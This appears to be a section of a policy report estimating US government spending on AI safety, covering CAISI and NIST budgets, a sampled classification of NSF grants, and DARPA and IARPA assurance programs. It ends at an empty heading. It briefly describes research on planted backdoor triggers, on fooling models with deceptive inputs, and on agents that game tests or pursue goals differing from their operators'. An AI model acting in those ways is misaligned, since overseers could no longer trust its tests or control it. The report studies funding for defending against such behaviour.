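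The European Union had not said how long its initial budget would last, so the Center for AI Policy assumed five years. If the period was three years, the EU's annual figure would be two-thirds higher. The group gave the American figure as a maximum of $10 million for "FY24/25", although in September 2024 Congress had provided money only for FY2024. Dividing the $10 million between two years gives $5 million a year, but the ceiling turned out to be $10 million in each year. The $10 million also leaves out whatever the institute received from the Technology Modernization Fund in July 2024.

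The group added that the United States invests far more in AI than the other countries with safety institutes, so its safety spending looks even smaller relative to its private investment. That is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it doesn't affect how much testing or research $10 million can fund.

Both groups counted an office's budget, so their figures are a fair measure of how much a government invested in its safety institute. Neither group tried to estimate how much of that budget paid for research.

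### Whether testing and standards count as research

The FY2026 explanatory statement funds CAISI "to advance AI research, standards, and testing" but doesn't divide the money among the three. Of the $16 million increase in NIST's FY2027 request, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems to find their capabilities, weaknesses and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research on the most advanced models and for publishing evaluations of them.

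Government statisticians generally define research as systematic work that adds to knowledge, and they exclude routine testing. The boundary is hard to draw for CAISI's work because the methods for testing AI are so new. Almost anyone would count developing a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon as research, but running the finished test on each new model is closer to routine testing. CAISI does both kinds of work, often with the same people.

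The Center for AI Policy argued for funding the institute because the field is new. It described safety evaluation as "very nascent" and pointed out that people often oppose mandatory testing by saying the methods are not ready. On this view, the institute's main job is to develop those methods, so its budget is research funding even when the immediate product is a test report. NIST pays for CAISI from its main research account, which gives this view some support.

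NIST's performance target supports a narrower view of how much CAISI funding counts as research, because the target would suit an inspection service as well as a laboratory. NIST measures the results of the FY2027 increase by the number of rapid testing and evaluation reports CAISI publishes. The target is eight reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to 12 and five by 2029.

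The submission allows three rough estimates of the research share of the increase:

- By purpose, the $5 million for research and published evaluations is 31 percent of the total.
- By type of spending, $3.8 million (24 percent) would go to outside research contracts and grants. This leaves out research by CAISI's own staff.
- By job title, nine of the 34 new positions (26 percent) are for research scientists or research engineers. Another five are for evaluation scientists, whose work could fall on either side of the line.

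If the same shares applied to CAISI's entire $27 million budget, about $6 million to $8 million would go to research. The three estimates agree partly by luck, since each leaves out different things. They probably understate the research share, because several of the other new staff, including computer scientists and data scientists, would also help develop new tests.

An estimator who counts only strictly defined research might therefore include about a third of CAISI's budget, while one who counts all work that makes AI safer would include all of it. This problem arises less often with NSF's safety grants, because NSF awards them for research projects. Adding CAISI's full budget to the SLES total combines research grants with the running costs of a testing office.

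### From AISI to CAISI

The June 2025 name change most affects estimates based on program titles. Counted this way, the institute's funding falls to zero in FY2026, although Congress gave its successor the same funding ceiling as before.

The mission changed too. The Biden administration wanted the institute to write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, run its own tests, and give regulators technical guidance on subjects such as watermarking, privacy and algorithmic discrimination. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". NIST (2026) lists CAISI's areas of focus as spreading the use of AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy AI securely and protecting American AI from adversaries.

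Some of the institute's work continued under CAISI. CAISI's FY2027 request covers testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, which an estimator using the narrow definition of AI safety would want to include. It also covers assessing Chinese models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values", which the same estimator would probably leave out. The original institute also had tasks outside the narrow definition, such as its work on watermarking and discrimination. No published breakdown shows how much either version spent on severe risks, so spending on narrow safety work could have risen or fallen while the total stayed at $10 million.

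NIST had an AI program long before it had a safety institute. Its Information Technology Laboratory still runs that program separately from CAISI, and the work includes research, testing, guidelines and standards. Subtracting CAISI's $11 million from NIST's AI total leaves about $45 million for the agency's other AI work in FY2026.

The case for including NIST's older AI program is strongest in estimates of funding for trustworthy AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is one of the main federal documents on that subject, and the older program's tests of reliability and security overlap with CAISI's. Counting all of NIST's AI work also avoids a break in the series at the change of name. The objection is that much of this work has little to do with severe risks, and some of it may concern the accuracy or usefulness of AI rather than safety in any sense. In an estimate of narrow AI safety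 funding, adding the older program would multiply NIST's contribution by about five on weak evidence.

The table shows the results of three counting rules, in millions of dollars.

| What the estimate includes | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with "AI safety" in their names | Up to 10 | 0 | 0 |
| AISI and CAISI, treated as one office | Up to 10 | 11 | 27 |
| All of NIST's AI work | 51 | 56 | 73 |

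The second row suits most estimates of narrow AI safety, as long as the estimator notes the change of mission and treats the figures as upper limits. The third row already includes CAISI, so adding the two rows would count its budget twice. The third row's figures also differ from NITRD's figures for NIST, so taking the NIST total from one source and the federal total from the other gives a slightly wrong share.

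## Estimating the trustworthy-AI share of NSF grants by reading them

NIST reports one total for all its AI work, but safety research at NSF is scattered among hundreds of grants a year, many of them from general programs. An estimator can find this work by reading grants and judging each one's purpose.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* (2023) is the main published estimate of this kind. The Federation read a random sample of 500 grants from FY2018 to FY2022 and estimated that 10 to 15 percent of AI grant money each year went to trustworthy AI. All 500 grants came from the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), which funds more AI research than any other part of NSF. The Federation warned that its figures were "neither exact nor conclusive".

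### Searching, sampling and sorting

The Federation started with NSF's public award search, limited to CISE. It entered nine terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "reinforcement learning", "natural language processing", the abbreviation of each, and "computer vision". The search returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year, many of them not about AI. The Federation accepted this because it wanted to include nearly every AI grant, and its readers could remove the irrelevant ones later.

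The Federation's search was wide. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) searched all of NSF for "artificial intelligence" and found 1,075 awards active between 1998 and 2017. The Federation found about as many in one directorate in a single year. Its search could still have missed some AI grants, because its list left out "deep learning", "neural network" and "robotics". In the 2020 study, only 146 of 3,074 robotics awards also matched "artificial intelligence". An abstract about safe robots might use none of the Federation's nine terms, although by 2018 many such abstracts would have mentioned machine learning.

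The Federation then gave every grant a random number and kept the 100 grants with the lowest numbers in each year. A joint project with separate award numbers for three universities had three chances of entering the sample. This should not bias the result, since the Federation measured shares of money and each record includes only one university's part of the funding.

Finally, the readers assigned each grant a main research direction based on its title and abstract. The Federation took most of its categories from NIST's list of the properties of trustworthy AI.

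| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Understanding how a system reaches its decisions | Finding which features of a résumé raise its score in an automated ranking |
| Robustness and safety | Reliability in unfamiliar conditions and against inputs designed to fool a system | Choosing training data that teaches a vision model useful patterns instead of spurious ones |
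| Fairness | Reducing harmful bias in models | Training a model out of a racial or gender bias |
| Privacy | Making AI less intrusive | An algorithm that learns without using private data |
| Capabilities | Better performance, and general resources such as computing clusters | A model that sets a record on a vision benchmark |
| Applications | Using existing AI methods in another field | Analyzing rainfall and temperature data to test a hypothesis about climate |
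| Other | Grants not about AI | Left out of the estimate |

The first four categories make up trustworthy AI. The robustness category includes defenses against adversaries, which NSF excluded from SLES.

Some grants also received a second or third label. For example, if a project's method performed better on a benchmark and was also easier to interpret, the Federation would label it capabilities first and interpretability second. A project that invented a method to solve a problem in another science could get either capabilities or applications as its main label, depending on which aim the reader thought was more central.

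### What the readers found

The Federation expressed its results as shares of CISE's AI grant money.

| Research direction | Share of AI grant money | Trend, FY2018 to FY2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | None clear |
| Interpretability | About 2% | No substantial growth |
| Fairness | About 2% | None clear |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 | Rising |
| All four, as the main focus | Usually 10% to 15% | None clear |
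| All four, as at least a partial focus | About 18% over five years | Not given |

The 18 percent includes the grants with a main focus on trustworthy AI. If the main-focus share averaged 12.5 percent, the midpoint of the yearly range, grants with only a secondary or tertiary focus received about 5.5 percent of the money. Counting those grants in full would then raise the estimate by more than two-fifths. Counting only half of their money would give a total of about 15 percent.

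The Federation's figures for privacy are inconsistent. In its summary, it described a rise from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, but in its detailed findings the share ends above 6 percent. The rise is also hard to reconcile with the flat total. If the other three directions had stayed at about 10 percent combined, the growth in privacy should have raised the total to about 15 percent. Perhaps the other directions' share fell as privacy's grew, or perhaps the yearly figures are too noisy to show either pattern reliably.

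### Comparison with dedicated programs

The Federation contrasted these shares with NSF's funding for programs devoted to trustworthy AI, which it put at around $20 million a year, or 2.5 percent of NSF's nearly $800 million for AI. It did not itemize the $20 million, but it mentioned SLES, the Fairness in Artificial Intelligence program, and a new research institute for trustworthy AI.

SLES, at its planned rate, accounts for about half of the sum. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a group of four universities led by the University of Maryland, adds about $4 million a year. Ventsias (2026) gives its NSF award as $20 million, and NSF expects to pay such awards over five years.

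A reader who sorted the TRAILS award by its title would count all $20 million as trustworthy AI, but the institute also funds other work. In August 2026 it gave just over $515,000 to five new projects, whose subjects included making drones safer, measuring how people express trust in AI, and helping local governments with AI policy. The drone project fits the Federation's robustness category, but the work on local government does not fit any of the four trustworthy categories.

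SLES and TRAILS both began in 2023, after the last year in the sample, so the 10 to 15 percent came from general programs and any earlier dedicated ones. Counting only programs named for AI safety would put NSF's spending on AI robustness in FY2021 at or near zero, while the Federation's 6 percent share implies about $21 million from CISE alone.

### Turning the share into dollars

The Federation did not convert its shares into dollars. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter of NSF's FY2023 budget request gives actual AI funding for FY2021 as $344.0 million at CISE and $701.8 million across the agency. Multiplying the Federation's shares by those totals gives the following amounts, in millions of dollars.

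| What counts | Share | CISE only | All of NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI as the main focus | 10–15% | 34–52 | 70–105 |
| Trustworthy AI as at least a partial focus | 18% | 62 | 126 |
| Robustness and safety | 6% | 21 | 42 |
| Interpretability | 2% | 7 | 14 |
| Fairness | 2% | 7 | 14 |

The CISE column covers the directorate that the Federation sampled. The last column also applies CISE's trustworthy-AI share to the rest of NSF's AI money, an assumption nobody has checked. That share is probably too high for mathematics and physical sciences, which had $110.6 million for AI, and for biology, which had $20.0 million, because many of their grants use AI to study something else. It could be too low for engineering, which had $85.9 million and funds robotics research jointly with CISE. If the other directorates' combined share were half of CISE's, the NSF total would be $52 million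 to $78 million.

The agency-wide total is itself uncertain, because NSF and others have published several figures for it.

| Year and basis | CISE, $ millions | All of NSF, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| FY2021, actual | 344.0 | 701.8 |
| FY2023, request | 369.8 | 734.4 |
| FY2024, current plan | 342.2 | 635.7 |
| FY2026, request | 284.5 | 655.2 |
| FY2027, request | Not used here | 655.2 |

The FY2024 and FY2026 figures come from the FY2026 edition of NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and the last row comes from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). NSF notes that its AI figures may overlap with other topics, so adding them to its totals for fields such as advanced manufacturing could count some funding twice.

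Some published totals are higher than the one in the FY2024 plan. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports that NSF funded over $800 million in "AI-related activities" in FY2023, which is close to the figure the Federation used. The NITRD estimate for FY2025 is $890.1 million, including the AI crosscut. Applying 10 to 15 percent to the NITRD figure gives $89 million to $134 million, about 40 percent more than the $64 million to $95 million from the FY2024 plan.

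### How many AI grants the sample contained

The sampling uncertainty depends on the number of AI grants in the sample, which was under 500 because the readers set aside every grant that was not about AI. The Federation did not state how many remained, but two rough calculations suggest the likely range.

The first starts from the roughly 500 new AI projects that GovCIO Media reported for all of NSF in FY2023. If CISE had half of them, in line with its share of the money, about 250 of the 1,000 grants in a year's search results would be AI grants, or 25 in each sample of 100. The estimate is probably too low, because one joint project can have several awards.

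The second uses the size of a typical grant. The AI awards in *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* averaged about $460,000. CISE's $344 million would pay for about 750 awards of that size, or 75 in each sample of 100. That is probably too high, because some of the money goes to large institutes and computing facilities.

The table shows the approximate 95 percent margin of error around a measured share of 6 percent, the figure for robustness and safety. The calculation treats all grants as the same size.

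| AI grants in each year's sample | Range for one year | Range for all five years together |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2% to 14% | 4% to 9% |
| 50 | 2% to 16% | 4% to 10% |
| 25 | 1% to 22% | 3% to 12% |

With 50 AI grants a year, 6 percent is three grants a year, or 15 over five years. The five-year range is about $13 million to $33 million a year at CISE, with a central figure of $21 million. The combined share for trustworthy AI is more reliable because it is based on more grants. For a measured share of 12.5 percent, the five-year range is about 9 to 17 percent.

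The Federation did not expect the proportions to shift much if it read 20 or 30 percent of the grants instead of 10 percent. That is reasonable for the combined share over five years. But a larger sample would make the estimate for a small category in a single year much more precise, since tripling the sample would cut the margin of error by about 40 percent.

The sample is weakest as evidence of trends. With 50 AI grants a year, five yearly estimates would typically span about ten percentage points by chance even if the true share never changed, so the flat total does not rule out a real rise or fall of several points. The growth in privacy research could also be partly due to chance. At 50 grants a year, the 2018 and 2022 samples might have contained three privacy grants in total, all in 2022. If the true share had been the same in both years, all three would still fall in the same year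 about a quarter of the time. However, the Federation saw the growth begin around FY2020, which makes a real increase more plausible than the two end points alone would.

### The effect of very large and very small grants

The Federation measured the share by dollars, so a single large award can dominate a year. Suppose one year's sample contained 40 AI grants of $500,000 each, five of them on trustworthy AI. The trustworthy share would be 12.5 percent. Adding a $20 million institute on another subject would cut it to about 6 percent, while one on trustworthy AI would raise it to about 56 percent.

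The sample may well have included such an award. NSF funded 14 AI institutes in FY2020 and FY2021, each expected to receive up to $20 million over five years. If CISE managed all 14 and the search found them, a one-in-ten sample had a 77 percent chance of including at least one. If CISE managed seven, the chance was about 52 percent. The distortion would be smaller if the database showed only the money NSF had committed so far. The Federation did not describe any adjustment for large awards.

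The 0.1 percent share for privacy in 2018 probably reflects one very small award, perhaps for a workshop. Even 75 AI grants at $460,000 each come to about $35 million, and 0.1 percent of that is $35,000, much less than an ordinary research grant. The Federation published its sample with the label it gave each grant, so anyone can check this.

### Judgment calls and abstracts

The Federation acknowledged that many of its labels were judgment calls. With 50 AI grants in a year's sample, moving one average-sized grant from capabilities to robustness changes that year's robustness share by two percentage points. Researchers who classify documents usually have two people label the same ones and report how often they agree. The Federation reported no such test. It also used its results to argue that NSF should spend more on trustworthy AI, an argument that a low share supports. There is no sign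 that this affected the labels, but an independent reading of the published sample would be a useful check.

The categories also make it hard to isolate funding for narrow AI safety. The robustness and safety category covers work on failures in unfamiliar conditions, much of which has little to do with loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Some interpretability research does bear on those risks. Counting every grant in both categories would give 8 percent of CISE's AI funding, or about $28 million in FY2021. Excluding any relevant work that the readers filed elsewhere, the narrow figure must be lower, but the published shares do not show by how much.

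Reading only titles and abstracts can make the estimate too low or too high. The Federation pointed out that it would miss aims that appear only in the full proposal, which would make the shares too low. Applicants can also exaggerate in their abstracts, since they know which subjects an agency favors and can easily add a sentence about trustworthiness. This matters most for the 18 percent figure, because one such sentence could be enough to give a grant a secondary label.

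The Federation proposed that NSF ask every AI applicant to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI. If NSF published the answers, estimators could read them along with the abstracts. But every applicant would have a reason to claim some contribution, so the partial-focus share would probably rise even if the research stayed the same.

Reading still has a large advantage over matching keywords. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, searched AI publications for terms linked to trustworthy AI. Its *Who Cares About Trust* reports that 322,209 publications, or 14 percent of the AI papers in CSET's collection, used at least one. CSET called this set "admittedly flawed" because papers often use such words in other senses. CSET's *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* found that half of researchers use "bias" for unfair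 discrimination and half for a part of an algorithm. The 14 percent falls within the Federation's range, but this is weak confirmation because CSET counted papers worldwide, while the Federation weighted American grants by dollar value.

### Changes since 2022

The sample ends in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it contains little or no research on the systems that now dominate discussions of AI safety. The Federation recommended more work on large models such as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Much of the official emphasis on trustworthy AI that prompted the study also came after the sampled grants. National strategies named trustworthiness as a goal in 2016 and 2019, but the stronger language the Federation cited was from 2023. The flat share up to FY2022 therefore doesn't show whether NSF's grants followed that language.

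NSF's priorities have changed since then. In the FY2023 request, NSF promised support for the "fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency, explainability, safety, security, and robustness" of AI. The corresponding list in the FY2026 request keeps explainability and robustness and adds software engineering for reliable AI programs, but no longer names fairness, ethics or safety. Fairness received about 2 percent of the money in the sample, so ending those grants completely would lower the total by about two points.

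The wording of grants has changed as well. *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*, from the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news outlet, reports that 34 percent of successful NSF grants contained terms related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in 2022 and 9 percent in 2025. The figures come from DeepAudit, a nonprofit that uses AI in its research, and cover all of NSF. The Federation had ignored passages about recruiting researchers from underrepresented groups, so most of this language would not have affected its fairness category. Still, the fall shows how quickly the text of abstracts can change. NSF may have funded different projects, applicants may have described similar projects in different words, or both. These explanations are hard to separate by reading only the abstracts of later grants.

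CISE may also become less representative of NSF as a whole. NSF's FY2026 request would cut CISE's AI funding to $284.5 million, 17 percent below the $342.2 million in the FY2024 plan, while raising NSF's total AI funding by 3 percent. AI funding would rise from $20.0 million to $50.0 million in biology and from $2.0 million to $24.0 million in the main geosciences programs. Applying the Federation's shares to the FY2026 request gives $28 million to $43 million for trustworthy AI at CISE, assuming the mix of grants has not changed since 2022.

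### Later attempts to classify grants

No published study appears to have repeated the Federation's exercise for later years or used a language model to classify federal awards by relevance to AI safety. Several projects have done related work on the same records.

*NSF-SciFy* (2025) extracted scientific claims from NSF's awards database, covering science in general. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examined how far researchers use language models in grant proposals, using every public award from NSF and the National Institutes of Health. Its researchers also obtained confidential proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones. Someone estimating the trustworthy-AI share with similar access could measure how often an abstract misstates a project's safety content, at least for the universities that agreed to take part. The growing use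 of language models in proposals could make this harder if the models add fashionable phrases to grants on unrelated subjects.

According to NSF, staff in CISE have their own classifier, built on BERT, an early language model from Google. It assigns each proposal to one of eight budget areas, including AI, advanced manufacturing, advanced wireless and microelectronics. A robustness project and a project to make AI training faster would presumably both go under AI. To separate them, NSF would have to define a safety category and label enough past proposals to train the tool on it.

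A modern language model could read all of the roughly 5,000 abstracts that the Federation found, which would eliminate the sampling error. Researchers could check the model's accuracy against the 500 grants that the Federation labelled by hand, though the check would only be as good as those labels. People would still have to write the definition that the model applies and decide how much of a grant to count when safety is its second or third aim.

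## DARPA and IARPA programs on AI assurance and security

NSF excluded research on hostile attacks from SLES, but the military and intelligence agencies fund that research, along with AI assurance research on self-driving vehicles and other machines that learn. One of these programs can have a larger budget than anything the government has labeled AI safety. DARPA budgeted $19 million for one in FY2025, almost twice the ceiling for the AI Safety Institute.

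DARPA belongs to the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense. The government created it after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. It has no laboratories. A program manager defines a problem, invites proposals, and pays universities and companies to work on it for a few years. IARPA does the same for the intelligence agencies, under the Director of National Intelligence.

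### How to find a program's budget

The best source for DARPA funding is the set of budget justification books that the Department of War sends to Congress each year. The books divide DARPA's money into program elements, which are numbered accounts with titles such as "Information & Communications Technology". Each element contains projects, and each project contains the programs named in press releases. An estimator has to read down to the program level. The department's summary list, in its *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026), covers $210.4 billion of research, development and testing for FY2026 but gives only one line to each element.

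Programs also move between budget lines. Forecast International, a defense market analysis firm, reports in *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) that the FY2026 request moved about $1.4 billion of work out of the Network-Centric Warfare Technology budget element and into new projects. Someone tracking a single project from year to year could mistake such a transfer for new money or a cut.

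Contract and grant records are a second source, but they show one award at a time, and awards grow. HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award data, has an entry (*HR00112020007*) for the University of Maryland's part of GARD, a DARPA program on defending AI against deceptive inputs. The award began at $186,000 for one year. DARPA extended it to May 2024 and had committed $3,077,884 by then, so a search in the first year would have found 6 percent of that total.

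HigherGov's *FA875018C0092* describes a contract in Malibu, California, for Assured Autonomy, another DARPA program. The contract's potential value rose from $9.96 million to $12.6 million. Its number begins with an Air Force code, so a search limited to awards signed by DARPA's own contracting office could miss it.

Some newer programs use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual rules for contracts and grants. A search limited to contracts and grants would miss these agreements.

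Press releases are the third source, but they usually give a program total or the maximum size of an award.

### The main programs

The table lists nine programs. "Not checked" means that the agency's budget documents may contain a figure that the table omits.

| Program | Question | Dates | Published money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI), DARPA | How can a learning system explain its decisions to the people using it? | Call for proposals August 2016, ended 2021 | Not checked |
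| Assured Autonomy, DARPA | How can engineers guarantee that machines relying on machine learning behave safely? | About 2018 to 2024 | One contract worth up to $12.6 million; program budget not checked |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), DARPA | What makes a system hard to fool? | 2019 to about 2024 | One award of $3.1 million; program budget not checked |
| Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), DARPA | Does combining neural networks with explicit rules make AI more dependable? | Call June 2022, funded FY2023 to FY2026 | $46.6 million over four years |
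| AI Quantified (AIQ), DARPA | Can mathematics predict when an AI system will work and when it will fail? | From 2024 | Not checked |
| Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), DARPA | How well do AI systems in the field withstand attack? | Call March 2025 | Not checked |
| Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), DARPA | Can AI combine the flexibility of machine learning with conclusions that people can verify? | From February 2026 | Not checked |
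| TrojAI, IARPA | Has an attacker planted hidden behavior in a trained AI system? | From 2019 | Not checked |
| BENGAL, IARPA | How do large language models fail or mislead, and how can analysts detect it? | From about 2023 | Not checked |

Much of the government's later interest in interpretability grew out of DARPA's Explainable AI program. According to StratML's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a copy of DARPA's description, the teams worked on systems that pick out events of interest from a mixture of media, such as video and text, and on systems that learn how an autonomous machine should make decisions. Slides by DARPA (2018) illustrated explainability with a system that identifies a Russian tank and gives the tank's rounded front fender as the reason.

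Assured Autonomy covered machines that keep learning or that meet untested conditions. The Malibu contractor's project used assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants, but they are harder to write for machine learning because nobody can list in advance everything the software will do.

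DARPA announced GARD in January 2019 in a notice, quoted by MeriTalk, which said that developing defenses "may prove significantly more difficult than designing new attacks". Researchers typically published defenses that others quickly broke, so DARPA wanted a theory of why systems are vulnerable. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a synopsis from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists the program's aims as finding weaknesses, working out which properties make a system robust, and encouraging better defenses. In December 2021 DARPA (2021) released a testbed, datasets and tools from the program so that anyone could evaluate a defense.

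Both programs had ended or nearly ended by the end of FY2024. The Maryland award ended in May 2024, and the Malibu contract's potential end date was 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year. The $32.8 million fall in DARPA's FY2025 request for core AI came from five finishing programs, including these two. If no new work offset part of the fall, the five received an average of about $6.6 million each in their last year. DARPA programs tend to shrink as they finish, so their middle years probably cost more.

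ANSR is the only one of the nine programs with a known budget for each year. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) takes these figures from DARPA's FY2026 budget book.

| | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR, $ millions | 9.62 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 4.0 |

Forecast International attributes the FY2026 drop to the program's move into another project and, probably, its approaching end. Funding over the four years totals $46.6 million, more than twice the planned total for SLES. ANSR's $19 million is about 6 percent of DARPA's $323.9 million for core AI in the official FY2025 estimate.

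ANSR's premise comes from DARPA's description of AI in three waves, which the agency has used since 2017. In the first wave, programmers wrote rules and logic. In the second, which includes today's language models, systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Third-wave systems are supposed to adapt to new situations and reason through new problems. DARPA hypothesized that combining the first two approaches would produce systems that cope better with unfamiliar conditions and give operators evidence for deciding whether to trust them.

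CLARA takes the same approach. According to Daigle's *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (2026), DARPA objects to the common practice of attaching a reasoning tool to a language model, because the learned part still dominates and gives weak assurance. It wants to integrate the two closely enough that formal proofs can support the system's conclusions. Grosof's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026) classes the work as basic research. The official notice, DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), nevertheless offers awards only as "other transaction" agreements for prototypes.

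SABER studies attacks on AI in the field. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they have complete control over the data. Nobody knows how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker must work through a camera, a radio link or a moving vehicle. DARPA's *SABER* also notes that earlier work on robustness focused on natural changes in conditions, such as weather or terrain.

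### IARPA's money

Budgets for IARPA programs are harder to find than DARPA's because the government publishes a total for national intelligence spending but no breakdown by program. Estimators have to rely on award records, contractors' announcements and whatever partner agencies disclose. Some information about TrojAI is available this way because NIST runs its public testing, in which research teams try to identify which trained models contain a hidden trigger. NIST's own AI budget may cover its staff time and computing for this work, so adding a TrojAI total to NIST's $51 million for FY2025 could count some of the money twice.

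Estimates should also not count all of IARPA's AI research as security research. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) lists five AI programs that the agency launched in April 2026. They would use AI to help engineers design circuits, to interpret satellite images, to decode slang, to locate a video from its sounds, and to assess neurological conditions from footage. None of their descriptions mentions assurance.

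### What AI Next's $2 billion covered

Counting DARPA's AI Next campaign is the clearest way to reach a safety total in the billions. DARPA announced the campaign in September 2018 as an investment of more than $2 billion over several years in new and existing programs. Forecast International writes that DARPA "devoted $2 billion in 2018" to it, which could be read as one year's spending, but DARPA's budget makes that very unlikely. *Information & Communications Technology* (2019) and *Defense Research Sciences* (2019) cover two of the budget elements that funded DARPA's computing research. Together, these elements totaled $783 million in FY2018, and they also funded many subjects other than AI.

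If DARPA spread the $2 billion over five years, it came to $400 million a year. The White House requested $459 million for AI at DARPA in FY2021, so the campaign probably included most of the agency's AI research.

The same budget books help show how much of the money was new. The table gives the two elements in millions of dollars. Figures from FY2020 onward are what DARPA requested or planned in March 2019.

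| Program element | FY2018 | FY2019 | FY2020 | FY2021 | FY2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information & Communications Technology | 379.6 | 405.0 | 442.6 | 435.7 | 461.9 |
| Defense Research Sciences | 403.4 | 422.7 | 432.3 | 431.4 | 414.4 |
| Of which mathematics and computer sciences | 174.7 | 188.6 | 220.8 | 236.7 | 226.1 |

The planned increases over the FY2018 level add up to about $314 million by FY2022. Even if all of that went to AI, it would be about 16 percent of the announced sum. DARPA could have added money in other elements, but the pattern suggests that most of AI Next was existing work or money moved from other subjects. Inside Defense Research Sciences, mathematics and computer sciences grew while the element as a whole stayed nearly flat. The growth in the other element did come during the campaign, since DARPA had expected in *Information & Communications Technology*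 (2017) to hold it at about $381 million in FY2022.

Most of the research aimed to make AI more capable. Alongside Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy, DARPA's 2018 slides list common-sense reasoning, machines that learn throughout their lives, brain-like computer chips, autonomous surveillance, hunting for intruders on networks, and prosthetic limbs that respond to the brain. Two of the listed applications, certifying software and speeding up security clearances, use AI to check ordinary software and job applicants, so they are not research on assuring AI itself.

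DARPA did not publish an assurance share for the AI Next campaign, but ANSR's known cost allows a rough guess. If Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD each cost about as much as ANSR, the three would total $140 million, or 7 percent of AI Next's $2 billion. If each cost twice as much, they would total $280 million, or 14 percent. Spread over five years, that is $28 million to $56 million a year. The program lines in the old budget books could replace this guess with actual figures. Counting the full $2 billion as safety funding probably overstates the assurance work by a factor of seven or more.

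### AI Forge

AI Forge is the federal program closest to the work of AI safety researchers outside government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a program, working with NSF and CAISI, on interpretability, adversarial robustness, and AI control, which covers ways to make systems carry out human intent and to correct them when they don't. DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and it launched AI Forge in June.

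DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out fifteen research challenges, five for each of three subjects. Several come from the literature on loss of control. One concerns "goal misgeneralization", in which a system performs well in training and then fails badly in a new situation. Another is to develop secure sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do, on the assumption that the agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's. A third concerns tests that capable agents can game once they learn they are being tested. DARPA also wants the research to lay the groundwork for human control over more capable future systems.

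DARPA's *AI Forge* and NSF's *AI Forge* both describe a forum of government, industry and academia, run by a nonprofit, that chooses and manages short university research projects called Project Ventures. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which operates the program's website, names the nonprofit as Riverside Research. A governing council picks which teams present at a "Pitch Day" and which of them win. Each project lasts 12 months, and its lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their time on it and share the results under a permissive open-source license.

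The DARPA and NSF program pages give no total budget, but the agencies have published project sizes. In its request for information, DARPA gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with several awards expected each year. GovSignals reports a cap of $1.5 million for the first round. The table shows what different numbers of awards would cost each year.

| Awards a year | At $750,000 | At $1.5 million | At $3 million |
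|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $3 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| 10 | $7.5 million | $15 million | $30 million |

The amount in the middle column is about the same as SLES funding in one of the program's two years. These sums exclude computing, because applicants must list their cloud computing needs separately from their main budgets. They also exclude Riverside Research's costs for running the program.

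In late August 2026, the first round had closed to applicants and GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, but no projects were active. The fiscal year ended five weeks later, so much of the first round's money may reach universities in FY2027, even if DARPA committed it to Riverside Research before then. For the second round, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* adds AI assurance as a fourth subject and sets new challenges, including control of AI systems that do research on their own. It also gives CAISI another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

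AI Forge funding will be hard to count. Riverside Research subcontracts with the universities, so a database of main awards may show one payment to a nonprofit, whereas for SLES it shows a separate grant to each university. Three agencies also run AI Forge together. If NSF and DARPA each report their contributions and a database also records the combined award, an estimator who adds all three will count the money twice.

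### Whether defense assurance counts as AI safety

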